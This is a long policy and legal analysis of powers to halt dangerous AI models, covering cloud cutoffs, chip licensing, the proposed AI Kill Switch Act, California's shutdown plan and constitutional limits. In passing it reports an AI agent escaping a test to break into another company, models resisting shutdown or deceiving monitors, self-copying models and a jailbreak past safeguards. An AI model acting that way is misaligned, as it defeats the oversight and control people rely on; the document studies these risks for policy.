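The powers that take effect immediately therefore depend on a danger to the grid or to computer security. Without such a danger, US officials could try to stretch a general law such as the Defense Production Act, or ask the cloud company to cut off the computing power voluntarily.

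### Two customers that Microsoft cut off

A cloud company can stop serving a large customer without a court order, as Microsoft has done twice. On 18 July 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later, Nayara's staff lost access to their Microsoft email, Teams and company data. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, saying that neither US nor Indian law required the cutoff. Microsoft restored the services after about a week, but by then Nayara had moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider.

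In the other case, the cutoff took longer and was more selective. On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September, it announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because the unit's use of them broke Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity.

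Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records, such as emails and financial statements, and had not read the customer's data. This shows that a provider can sometimes establish misuse without opening a customer's files. But seven weeks passed between the first report and the announcement, and *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the newspaper's story. A developer warned of a cutoff could also move its model weights.

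The Nayara case is stronger evidence that a cloud company can act quickly than that it can judge well whom to cut off. Microsoft already knew the customer's name, so it had nothing to investigate. It reversed the decision once it faced a judge. Cut-offs like this also give foreign companies a reason to leave American clouds, so if governments often used cloud companies to enforce their orders, fewer of the customers they worried about would still be there to cut off.

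### Governing AI through the cloud

Lennart Heim and colleagues made the most detailed case for using cloud companies to help regulate AI in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argued that these companies could secure valuable models against theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what customers are doing, and enforce the rules by restricting access. A government would then oversee a few large providers instead of trying to find every developer.

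Cloud companies already collect much of the information needed to identify large training runs. They know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so they can estimate the size of a run without seeing the model. For example, 25,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and working at 40% of that speed, perform 10¹⁹ operations per second. In 116 days they perform 10²⁶, the threshold at which President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a model. A customer could try to hide a run by splitting it across several accounts or providers, but chips in different places train a model together much less efficiently.

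Governments have adopted only parts of the proposal. The US customer identification rule would have introduced the record-keeping. The chip rules of 2026 require exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, but mainly to find out whether those customers are Chinese. They don't require anyone to check whether a customer's model is dangerous, and they don't give officials a way to order a cloud company to stop it.

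Such a channel would be useful, but the proposal is better suited to supervision than to emergencies. A provider has plenty of time to notice a 116-day training run, but it has no comparable way to recognise a dangerous model in use, because the chips and network traffic may look much the same as those of a harmless model of similar size.

### How to find one customer's workload

How hard it is to cut off the computing power depends on what officials know when they call. The mid-sized firm in the earlier example runs an adapted frontier model on leased machines. Suppose it uses 64 of a data centre's 100,000 chips.

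If officials know the firm's name, the cloud company can use the firm's account to find the machines it is using. It can then block their network connections, save a copy of their memory and storage for investigators, and shut them down. The other 99,936 chips would keep running. Cutting the building's electricity would stop all 100,000. The Texas law would not help, because 64 chips use less than a thousandth of its 75 MW threshold.

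If officials know only that an attack is coming from somewhere in the data centre, the cloud company can trace the traffic to a machine and then to an account. This takes longer if the firm has hidden its traffic behind other computers. If the firm rented the chips through a reseller, the cloud company may see only the reseller's account. Suspending that account could cut off hundreds of innocent customers, so the reseller would have to identify the right one.

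The hardest case is a model that officials can name but cannot locate. They might ask every cloud company to search for the weights, but a customer can rename or alter the file. The customer can also use confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip is working on it, so the cloud company cannot read it. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this protection, and they would lose it if cloud companies had a general duty to inspect customers' files.

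Suspending an account may stop too much, even if the account is correctly identified. If a cloud company suspended OpenAI's account to stop one model, it could also stop OpenAI's other models and the products that depend on them. Officials would do better to name the model, let the developer choose how to stop it, and turn to the cloud company if the developer fails. Cloud companies could prepare by keeping an emergency contact who can act at any hour and recording which accounts run hospital or emergency services.

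### Controls built into the chips

Some researchers want to build the control into the chip so that it would work even if the data centre did not cooperate. The simplest version verifies a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for exported advanced chips. This could expose smuggling, but it would not reveal which model a chip is running.

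Offline licensing, which researchers at RAND described in 2024, comes closer to an off switch. Each chip would work only with a digital licence, signed by the manufacturer or a regulator, for a set period or amount of computing. In an emergency, the manufacturer or regulator would stop renewing the licence, and the chip would stop when its current licence ran out, without anyone having to send a shutdown command.

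A chip with a 30-day licence could run a dangerous model for up to a month after the authority decided to stop it. A one-hour licence would reduce that delay to an hour at most, but a technical fault at the licensing office could then cut off every hospital and bank that relied on the chips. With either licence, cutting off a chip would stop everything running on it, because the licence would not distinguish between models.

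Nvidia opposes built-in kill switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that hackers could exploit them. This objection is strong against a remote command that disables chips immediately, but weaker against location checks, which don't let an attacker switch anything off. Nvidia itself later developed optional software that can help customers locate their chips.

Foreign buyers may be the larger obstacle. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing. China and many other countries would have a strong reason to buy from another supplier if Washington could openly disable the chips it sold them. The controls would also spread slowly, because companies have already installed millions of chips without them. For the next few years, a government that wants to stop a model through its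 chips will still have to contact the data centre's operator.

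## What new halt powers have been proposed?

Several recent proposals would let a government order a developer, rather than a data centre, to stop a dangerous model. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. None of the proposals had become law by early December.

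### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The bill gives its powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. At an illustrative $2 an hour for each H100 chip, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, slightly less than the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

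The text published by the US House of Representatives does not specify which date's cloud price applies. If officials use the price on the day of the order, a model could drop out of coverage as computing gets cheaper. The Secretary would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and those updates could fix the problem.

A company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The mid-sized firm in the earlier example, which runs an adapted frontier model on leased machines, would almost certainly fall below that threshold. A developer that only publishes weights would fall outside the bill because it does not host the system.

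The revenue test leaves it unclear whether an order could cover a new model. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer could argue that no order can cover it until 2028. The government could reply that the company qualifies through its older models, and that an order can then cover any of its systems above the $100 million threshold. The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but Congress could easily remove the doubt by counting a company's revenue from all its AI systems.

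### Shutdown duties and graduated measures

Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. An order "may include" these actions, which leaves room for others, but the list does not mention training. A developer told to abandon a training run could therefore reasonably argue that Congress had not clearly authorised such an order.

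The bill requires the Secretary, when writing the rules on this duty, to consider a graduated approach for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the model's responses, reduce its computing power, disable one capability or move customers to an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A sudden shutdown might leave a hospital without a model it depends on, but the hospital could keep working if its software switched to an older version.

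### Four kinds of incident

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
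- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. All four kinds of incident count only if they happen outside structured testing, such as "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

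Parts of this definition are very broad. Chatbots and agents often misunderstand instructions, and a small misunderstanding in a "high-stakes context" could count as loss of control. Because an order must be proportionate, the Secretary could not shut down a model over a trivial mistake, but could still issue a milder order. Concealment is harder to establish, because officials would need evidence that the model was hiding a capability, not just that a monitor had missed it.

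The definition fits misuse poorly. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, the system might be doing what its user asked. The government could still argue that the developer had not intended this, but only after ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million. The jailbreak behind the June 2026 order would probably not have qualified, because users got around the safeguards and nobody had reported deaths or large losses.

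### How an order would work

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (technical records of what the system has been doing), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary then checks compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review, and reports to Congress. These steps would make the order much easier to examine afterwards than Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which came with no published evidence.

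The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request does not pause the order. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal, so the company has its answer within seven days of the order. It can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order.

Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company with annual turnover of $40 billion, the higher fine equals about 18% of average daily turnover, while the EU limits its daily penalties to 5%. The Secretary must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a fine. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which might matter more than the fine to a company that could afford to pay it.

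Under the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exemption could weaken the whole scheme, because a developer whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency might escape any fine, even though the bill is meant to prevent that failure. Congress could keep the exemption for late paperwork and remove it for emergency orders.

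The bill sets no conditions for restart. A shutdown order could set its own, but the bill does not require the Secretary to say what repair would be enough or to review the shutdown after a set time.

### The bill's prospects

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported at the end of November that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and will control the chamber.

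Supporters argue that the bill fills an obvious gap. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that escapes human control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). He is right about US federal law, and requiring developers to maintain a working shutdown mechanism would be valuable even if the Secretary never issued an order.

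### Other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on the same day, concentrates on supervision. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and continuing risk assessments, with requirements that vary by developer size. These duties would give officials some of the knowledge that the FDA has when it imposes a clinical hold, but not the power to halt a model.

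After the July incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline of a revised version. It would add an Office of AI Security and penalties for near misses, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI commentary for corporate risk managers. She had not published the full text by the end of November.

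The outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published the same day, does include a halt power. It would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", so officials could act before an incident, unlike under the Kill Switch Act. Bureau of AI objects that neither this phrase nor California's reference to an "emergency" specifies what evidence would be enough to justify a halt. This is a fair criticism of the outline, but a finished bill could answer it with examples and a standard of proof, without trying to list every possible danger.

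The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. A developer that refused could not release its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it did. Only a refusal to cooperate would block a release, so a developer that handed over everything could still release a model that tested badly. The programme would inform a later plan for permanent rules.

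In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI laboratories, and let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, who had defended the June order against Anthropic, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company would use regulation to hold back its rivals. The objection has some merit for expensive testing requirements, which a rich developer can meet more easily than a new one, but little for the Kill Switch Act, which exempts small companies through a revenue threshold.

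### California's proposed shutdown order

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned recommendations on AI safety. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited individuals' apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, as well as AI agents that had defeated security measures. A panel of four experts advised on the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state released on 18 November.

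The report recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, with court review afterwards. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. A cooperative developer could therefore choose the least damaging method, and the state would step in if the developer failed to act. The weakness is that establishing a refusal takes time, so a law would need to give the company a short deadline, perhaps of hours, and treat silence as a refusal.

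Shutdown would be the last of several layers of containment. Developers would have to write containment protocols, have them verified and demonstrate that they can shut down their models. Independent testing would cover training and development as well as deployment. The report also proposes shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, whereas the Kill Switch Act would allow companies 15 days. The deadline matters for any halt power because officials cannot respond to an incident that nobody has reported.

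The report also proposes a standby power to limit AI research carried out by AI. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A cap would slow this process without switching off any product that customers use, so it would disrupt the public much less than a shutdown. But it would be harder to enforce, because the same chips can run a customer's coding task and, hours later, the developer's own experiments.

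Legislators took up parts of the report when they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and outsiders would verify the laboratories' monthly safety reports, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Another bill, the Assure Act, would place independent safety auditors in major AI companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

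Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the Legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Congress could complicate this, because the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new obligations on audits, incident reporting and risk transparency. Under that wording, California might keep its shutdown order but lose the reporting officials need to decide when to use it. Trahan's November outline would instead preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one.

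| Feature | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | California's shutdown order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | Refusal to take part in federal testing | An emergency that the company refuses to contain |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security | Congress, through a ban in the statute | State officials |
| Addressee | Large companies that offer costly AI systems to others | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | AI developers |
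| Permitted measure | Any proportionate action, including shutdown | A ban on release | Immediate shutdown |
| Hearing | Reconsideration and court review afterwards | None before the ban applies | Court review after the order takes effect |
| Restart | No stated test | Compliance with the programme | Left for legislators to define |

### A British amendment and an international halt

In the United Kingdom, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI emergencies through data centres. This approach would help most if the developer were abroad or refused to cooperate. Ministers would also not have to write emergency regulations during the crisis, though officials would still have to identify the right machines.

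No national proposal can stop developers in every country from training more capable models. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, published a draft international agreement intended to do so. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order, and prohibit research that could make smaller runs equally dangerous. People could keep using existing models. Governments would track AI chips and inspect how their owners used them, because the two countries would not trust each other's promises.

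The trigger is an amount of computation, so officials would not have to wait for an accident or prove that a particular model is dangerous. But a fixed limit would also stop harmless research and become less reliable as developers learn to build capable models with less computation. The researchers acknowledged that governments lacked the political will for such an agreement.

A milder proposal has more support inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to a report by IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on managing these risks and on verification. This work would make an agreement to halt training more practical, because governments cannot rely on a halt they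 cannot check.

### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the July 2026 incident?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not have allowed an order against OpenAI.

The main obstacle is the exemption for testing. OpenAI described the episode as part of "an internal evaluation" that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks. If everything that follows from a structured test counts as testing, the break-in was not a covered incident. The government could respond that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agent was no longer in one. This is a good argument that the break-in was not red-teaming, but the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

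It is also unclear whether the bill covered OpenAI's unreleased model, which the agent combined with one of OpenAI's GPT models. A covered company must make the technology "available to a third party", and OpenAI could say that it had not offered the unreleased model to anyone or earned any revenue from it. The government could point to the released models OpenAI sells. As with newly launched models, the result depends on whether a company qualifies separately for each system.

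OpenAI might also deny that it had lost control in the bill's sense. The test had prompted the models to attack, so the agent was arguably pursuing its assigned goal against the wrong target. This is the weakest of the three defences, because OpenAI clearly did not intend an attack on another company's systems, and a court would be unlikely to read "goal" that broadly.

Congress could solve most of the problem with a small change that exempts only conduct that stays inside the test environment and states that any system a company possesses can give rise to an incident. Removing the testing exemption altogether would be a mistake because it would give developers a strong reason to test less. Developers deliberately test whether models will resist shutdown or deceive their monitors, and some models do. Without the exemption, each such result could let the government halt the model.

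Other laws can deal with the consequences of an escape. Bonta sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A win might make every developer more careful, but it would come long after the attacks.

### Acting early on weak evidence or late on strong evidence

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The emergency power in the bill itself is narrower, because it begins only when an incident "has occurred". If investigators found that a model was likely to attack a power company the next day, the Secretary might have to wait for the attack. The Secretary could act sooner if the model had already hidden its plan from a monitor, but would have to prove the concealment.

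The British emergency law is better designed in this respect, because ministers can act when an emergency is "about to occur". The FDA can put a drug trial on hold when it has too little information to assess the risk. An AI law could similarly allow a short suspension if a developer withheld evidence officials needed. Otherwise, a company that kept poor records would be less likely to face an order than one that documented its model's failures.

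There are also serious arguments against acting early. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. A California Assembly analysis quotes a similar warning that waiting for stronger evidence could "even make mitigation impossible". Both concern policy in general, and a temporary order is easier to reverse than a statute, which makes acting early more acceptable. But a mistaken shutdown still harms everyone who relies on the model. Officials could also use a vague trigger against a company they dislike, as some observers suspected in June.

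#### Matching the evidence to the measure

A simple calculation shows why one standard of proof should not apply to every measure. A halt is worth its cost if

p × r × H > C

where p is the probability of the harm without a halt, r is the share of the harm the halt would prevent, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the halt. Suppose an attack would cause $20 billion in damage. A three-day shutdown that cost users $200 million and prevented half the damage would be worthwhile if the attack were more than 2% likely. Slowing the model might cost $10 million and prevent a fifth of the damage, so it would be worthwhile at 0.25%.

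These figures are invented, and officials will rarely know the real ones. They also leave out deaths and the effect on public trust. But the calculation shows a flaw in the Kill Switch Act, which requires a completed incident for every emergency order, even one that only slows a model down. The bill already uses a "credible risk" standard for the graduated measures that companies must be ready to take. Congress could let the Secretary order the milder measures under that standard and reserve a full shutdown for an incident that has happened or is about to happen.

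The standard of evidence should also rise with time. On the first day, officials may have only a few logs and an employee's concerns, and a short suspension limits the harm if they are wrong. After a week, they should have had time to examine the model, so an extension should require stronger evidence. This rule would give the company some protection without making the government wait for proof before its first order.

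Any such rule depends on who supplies the evidence. Developers hold most of it and have a reason to interpret it reassuringly. Auditors can help, but the companies they examine often choose them. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. California's report therefore suggests that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. It also suggests extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could matter as much as changing how auditors are chosen, as the tip about Peach Bottom showed.

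## What do property, due process and free speech rights require?

Even if Congress gives officials a clear power to halt AI systems, a company can argue that a halt order violates the US Constitution. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking private property without "just compensation", or depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process of law. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech. No court had ruled on a halt order against an AI model by early December 2026, so predictions must rely on cases about buildings, mines, spoiled food and, most recently, the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

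### When must the government pay?

The government must pay when it takes property for its own use. It may also have to pay when a regulation severely restricts what owners can do with property they keep. A developer's unpublished weights are probably property for this purpose, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets.

Courts judge most restrictions under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let New York stop the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above it. Courts weigh the economic effect on the owner, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the character of the government's action, where a safety rule is easier to defend than a physical seizure.

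#### An 18-day suspension

Anthropic would probably have lost a property claim over the June 2026 order, which lasted 18 days. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months. The Supreme Court held that the moratorium was not automatically a taking and that courts should apply the *Penn Central* test, though it suggested that a moratorium lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

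If a model earned $1 billion a year, an 18-day suspension would cost its developer about $49 million, or 5% of the model's annual revenue. Anthropic also kept selling its other models. Courts have rejected claims over longer safety restrictions. In 2009, for example, a federal appeals court denied compensation to Rose Acre Farms, an egg producer that could not sell in-shell eggs from certain henhouses for many months because of salmonella.

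#### An indefinite ban

An AI developer would have a better claim against an indefinite ban, but the government would still be more likely to win. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state barred him from building houses on them. The Supreme Court held that a state must compensate the owner if it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited that use.

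A model that nobody may use commercially looks similar, but the Court said in the same opinion that owners of personal property (property other than land) should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. Weights are personal property, so a court would probably apply *Penn Central*, and the result would depend on the evidence. The developer would have the strongest case if officials approved the model's release and later banned it on weak evidence. If the model clearly helped people build weapons, the government could argue that nobody ever had a right to sell it.

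#### An order to delete the weights

The government does not always have to pay for property it destroys in an emergency. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia made owners cut down red cedars that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards. The Supreme Court held that the state did not have to pay for the trees. *United States v. Caltex* (1952) concerned oil terminals in Manila that the US Army blew up as Japanese troops approached. The government paid for fuel and transport equipment, but the Court held that it owed nothing for the terminals.

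If a model were copying itself from server to server, *Caltex* would give the government a strong defence for deleting the copies. It would help much less if the only copy were on a disconnected drive, because officials could lock the drive away instead of deleting the copy. An order to delete that copy would give the developer its strongest property claim. The law is also less settled than these old cases suggest. In 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Vicki Baker, a Texas woman whose home was wrecked by police pursuing a fugitive. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the Court had never decided whether necessity always excuses the government from paying.

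If the government kept a model's weights for its own use, it would almost certainly have to pay the owner. The Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the government must pay when it appropriates personal property, in that case a share of farmers' raisins.

A property claim is also normally available only if officials had authority to issue the order, so a company that proves they had none may get the order cancelled but receive no money. The same appeals court loosened this rule in 2024, when it let landlords seek compensation for a pandemic eviction ban that the Supreme Court had found unauthorised. A developer might therefore still be able to seek compensation for an order like the one in June, even if export law did not authorise it.

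### When can officials act before a hearing?

Due process usually requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something important, but courts have long made an exception for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), a warehouse refused to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that city inspectors considered rotten. The Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy bad food without a hearing first, because the owner could sue afterwards and recover its losses if the food had been sound.

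Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned disability benefits, courts in due process cases have weighed three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards. A developer could have a strong case on the first two. A shutdown might cost it millions of dollars a day, and officials could easily misread technical evidence that the company understands better. The result would therefore depend mainly on urgency. If a model were attacking a hospital, officials could act at once. If they had known about a weakness for three weeks, they would struggle to justify not giving the company a day to respond.

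*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is the closest comparison to the AI Kill Switch Act. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the government's power to stop dangerous mining immediately, because the statute set a clear standard and provided prompt review.

| Feature | Mining law in *Hodel* | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Immediate danger to the public, or imminent and serious environmental harm | A covered incident has occurred |
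| First review | Decision within 5 days of a request for temporary relief | Decision within 5 days of a request, but silence counts as refusal |
| Hearing | Near the mine within 30 days, or the order lapses | None required |
| Court | Review of the agency's decision | Petition within 60 days of the order |

The bill would probably survive a challenge to its timetable as a whole, because its first review is about as fast as the one in *Hodel*. A company would have a better chance of winning a challenge to a particular order that lasted for months, because no independent official has to hear the company. Congress could remove most of the risk by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to give reasons and having each order lapse after 30 days unless the company has had a hearing.

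Short orders raise a different problem, because they may end before anyone reviews them. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a racehorse trainer whom New York suspended for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, but ruled against the state because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards.

### Does the First Amendment protect an AI model?

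A developer could also argue that a halt order restricts speech. The strength of that argument depends on whether the order affects the developer's code, the model's weights or its outputs.

The leading case on code is *Bernstein*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government said he needed an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The appeals court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. Courts may therefore draw on the panel's reasoning but don't have to follow it.

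In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They read the appeals decision in *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, although the panel left that question open. Their conclusion about weights is still reasonable because people use weights to run a model and rarely to communicate an idea. A laboratory that published weights for other researchers to study would have a better free speech claim than a company that kept them on its servers.

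A model's outputs look more like speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges users' posts according to its own standards. A developer could argue that it does the same when it trains a model to refuse some requests and to answer others in a particular way. But the Court did not decide whether a company also expresses itself through algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, doubted that a decision left to an AI tool would always count as a person's expression. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech.

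Users have a simpler free speech claim, since people have a right to receive information and to write with whatever tool they choose. Mark and Scher likewise think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a model, but does not give the model its own rights.

#### How a court would judge a halt order

Even if the First Amendment applied, a court could uphold an order aimed at a dangerous capability. In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok to end its Chinese ownership or close in the United States. The Court assumed that the law affected speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, because the government was concerned about China's access to data on 170 million Americans, not about what people posted. Under this test, a restriction must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially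 more speech than necessary.

An order to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks would probably face the same test. The government would find it harder to defend than the TikTok law, because Congress had studied TikTok for years and gave the company 270 days to comply. An emergency order would have much less evidence behind it. A judge would also ask why officials had to stop the whole model if the developer could disable just the dangerous capability.

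An order issued because officials disliked a model's political answers would almost certainly fail, because courts apply a far stricter test to restrictions based on viewpoint. Mark and Scher expect a similarly strict test if the government classified AI research as secret, with the government having to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think a requirement to get approval before releasing a model is easier to defend if it includes adequate procedural safeguards.

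### Anthropic's fight over the "supply chain risk" label

Officials can also violate the First Amendment by punishing a company for what it has said. Anthropic accuses the Pentagon of doing this by designating the company a supply chain risk in early March 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Claude stayed available to the public, so the designation was not a halt order, but the litigation shows how judges might treat a company's claim of retaliation.

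The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which led to cases in two courts. Anthropic won the first and lost the second.

| | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
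| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |
| Hearing | Required beforehand | Sufficient afterwards |

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied heavily on officials' words. Defense Secretary Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and the Pentagon's risk memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the measures and that the government had not shown it would have taken them anyway.

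The government argued that the dispute was about a contract term, not speech. It said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without commenting publicly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish the company's public statements. It also argued that it did not have to give Anthropic a hearing beforehand because the company could ask for reconsideration or go to court afterwards.

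Judge Lin's ruling on due process shows how a hearing can prevent a factual error. The Pentagon had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. In court, Anthropic provided undisputed evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The company could have corrected the error in a day if officials had shown it the memo. Instead, it first learned of the factual basis for the designation during the litigation.

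In its own *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit sided with the government under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this does not require a bad motive. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also held that the need for speed justified delaying the hearing until after the exclusion, and that skipping advance notice under the 2018 law was harmless because Anthropic later made its case and lost.

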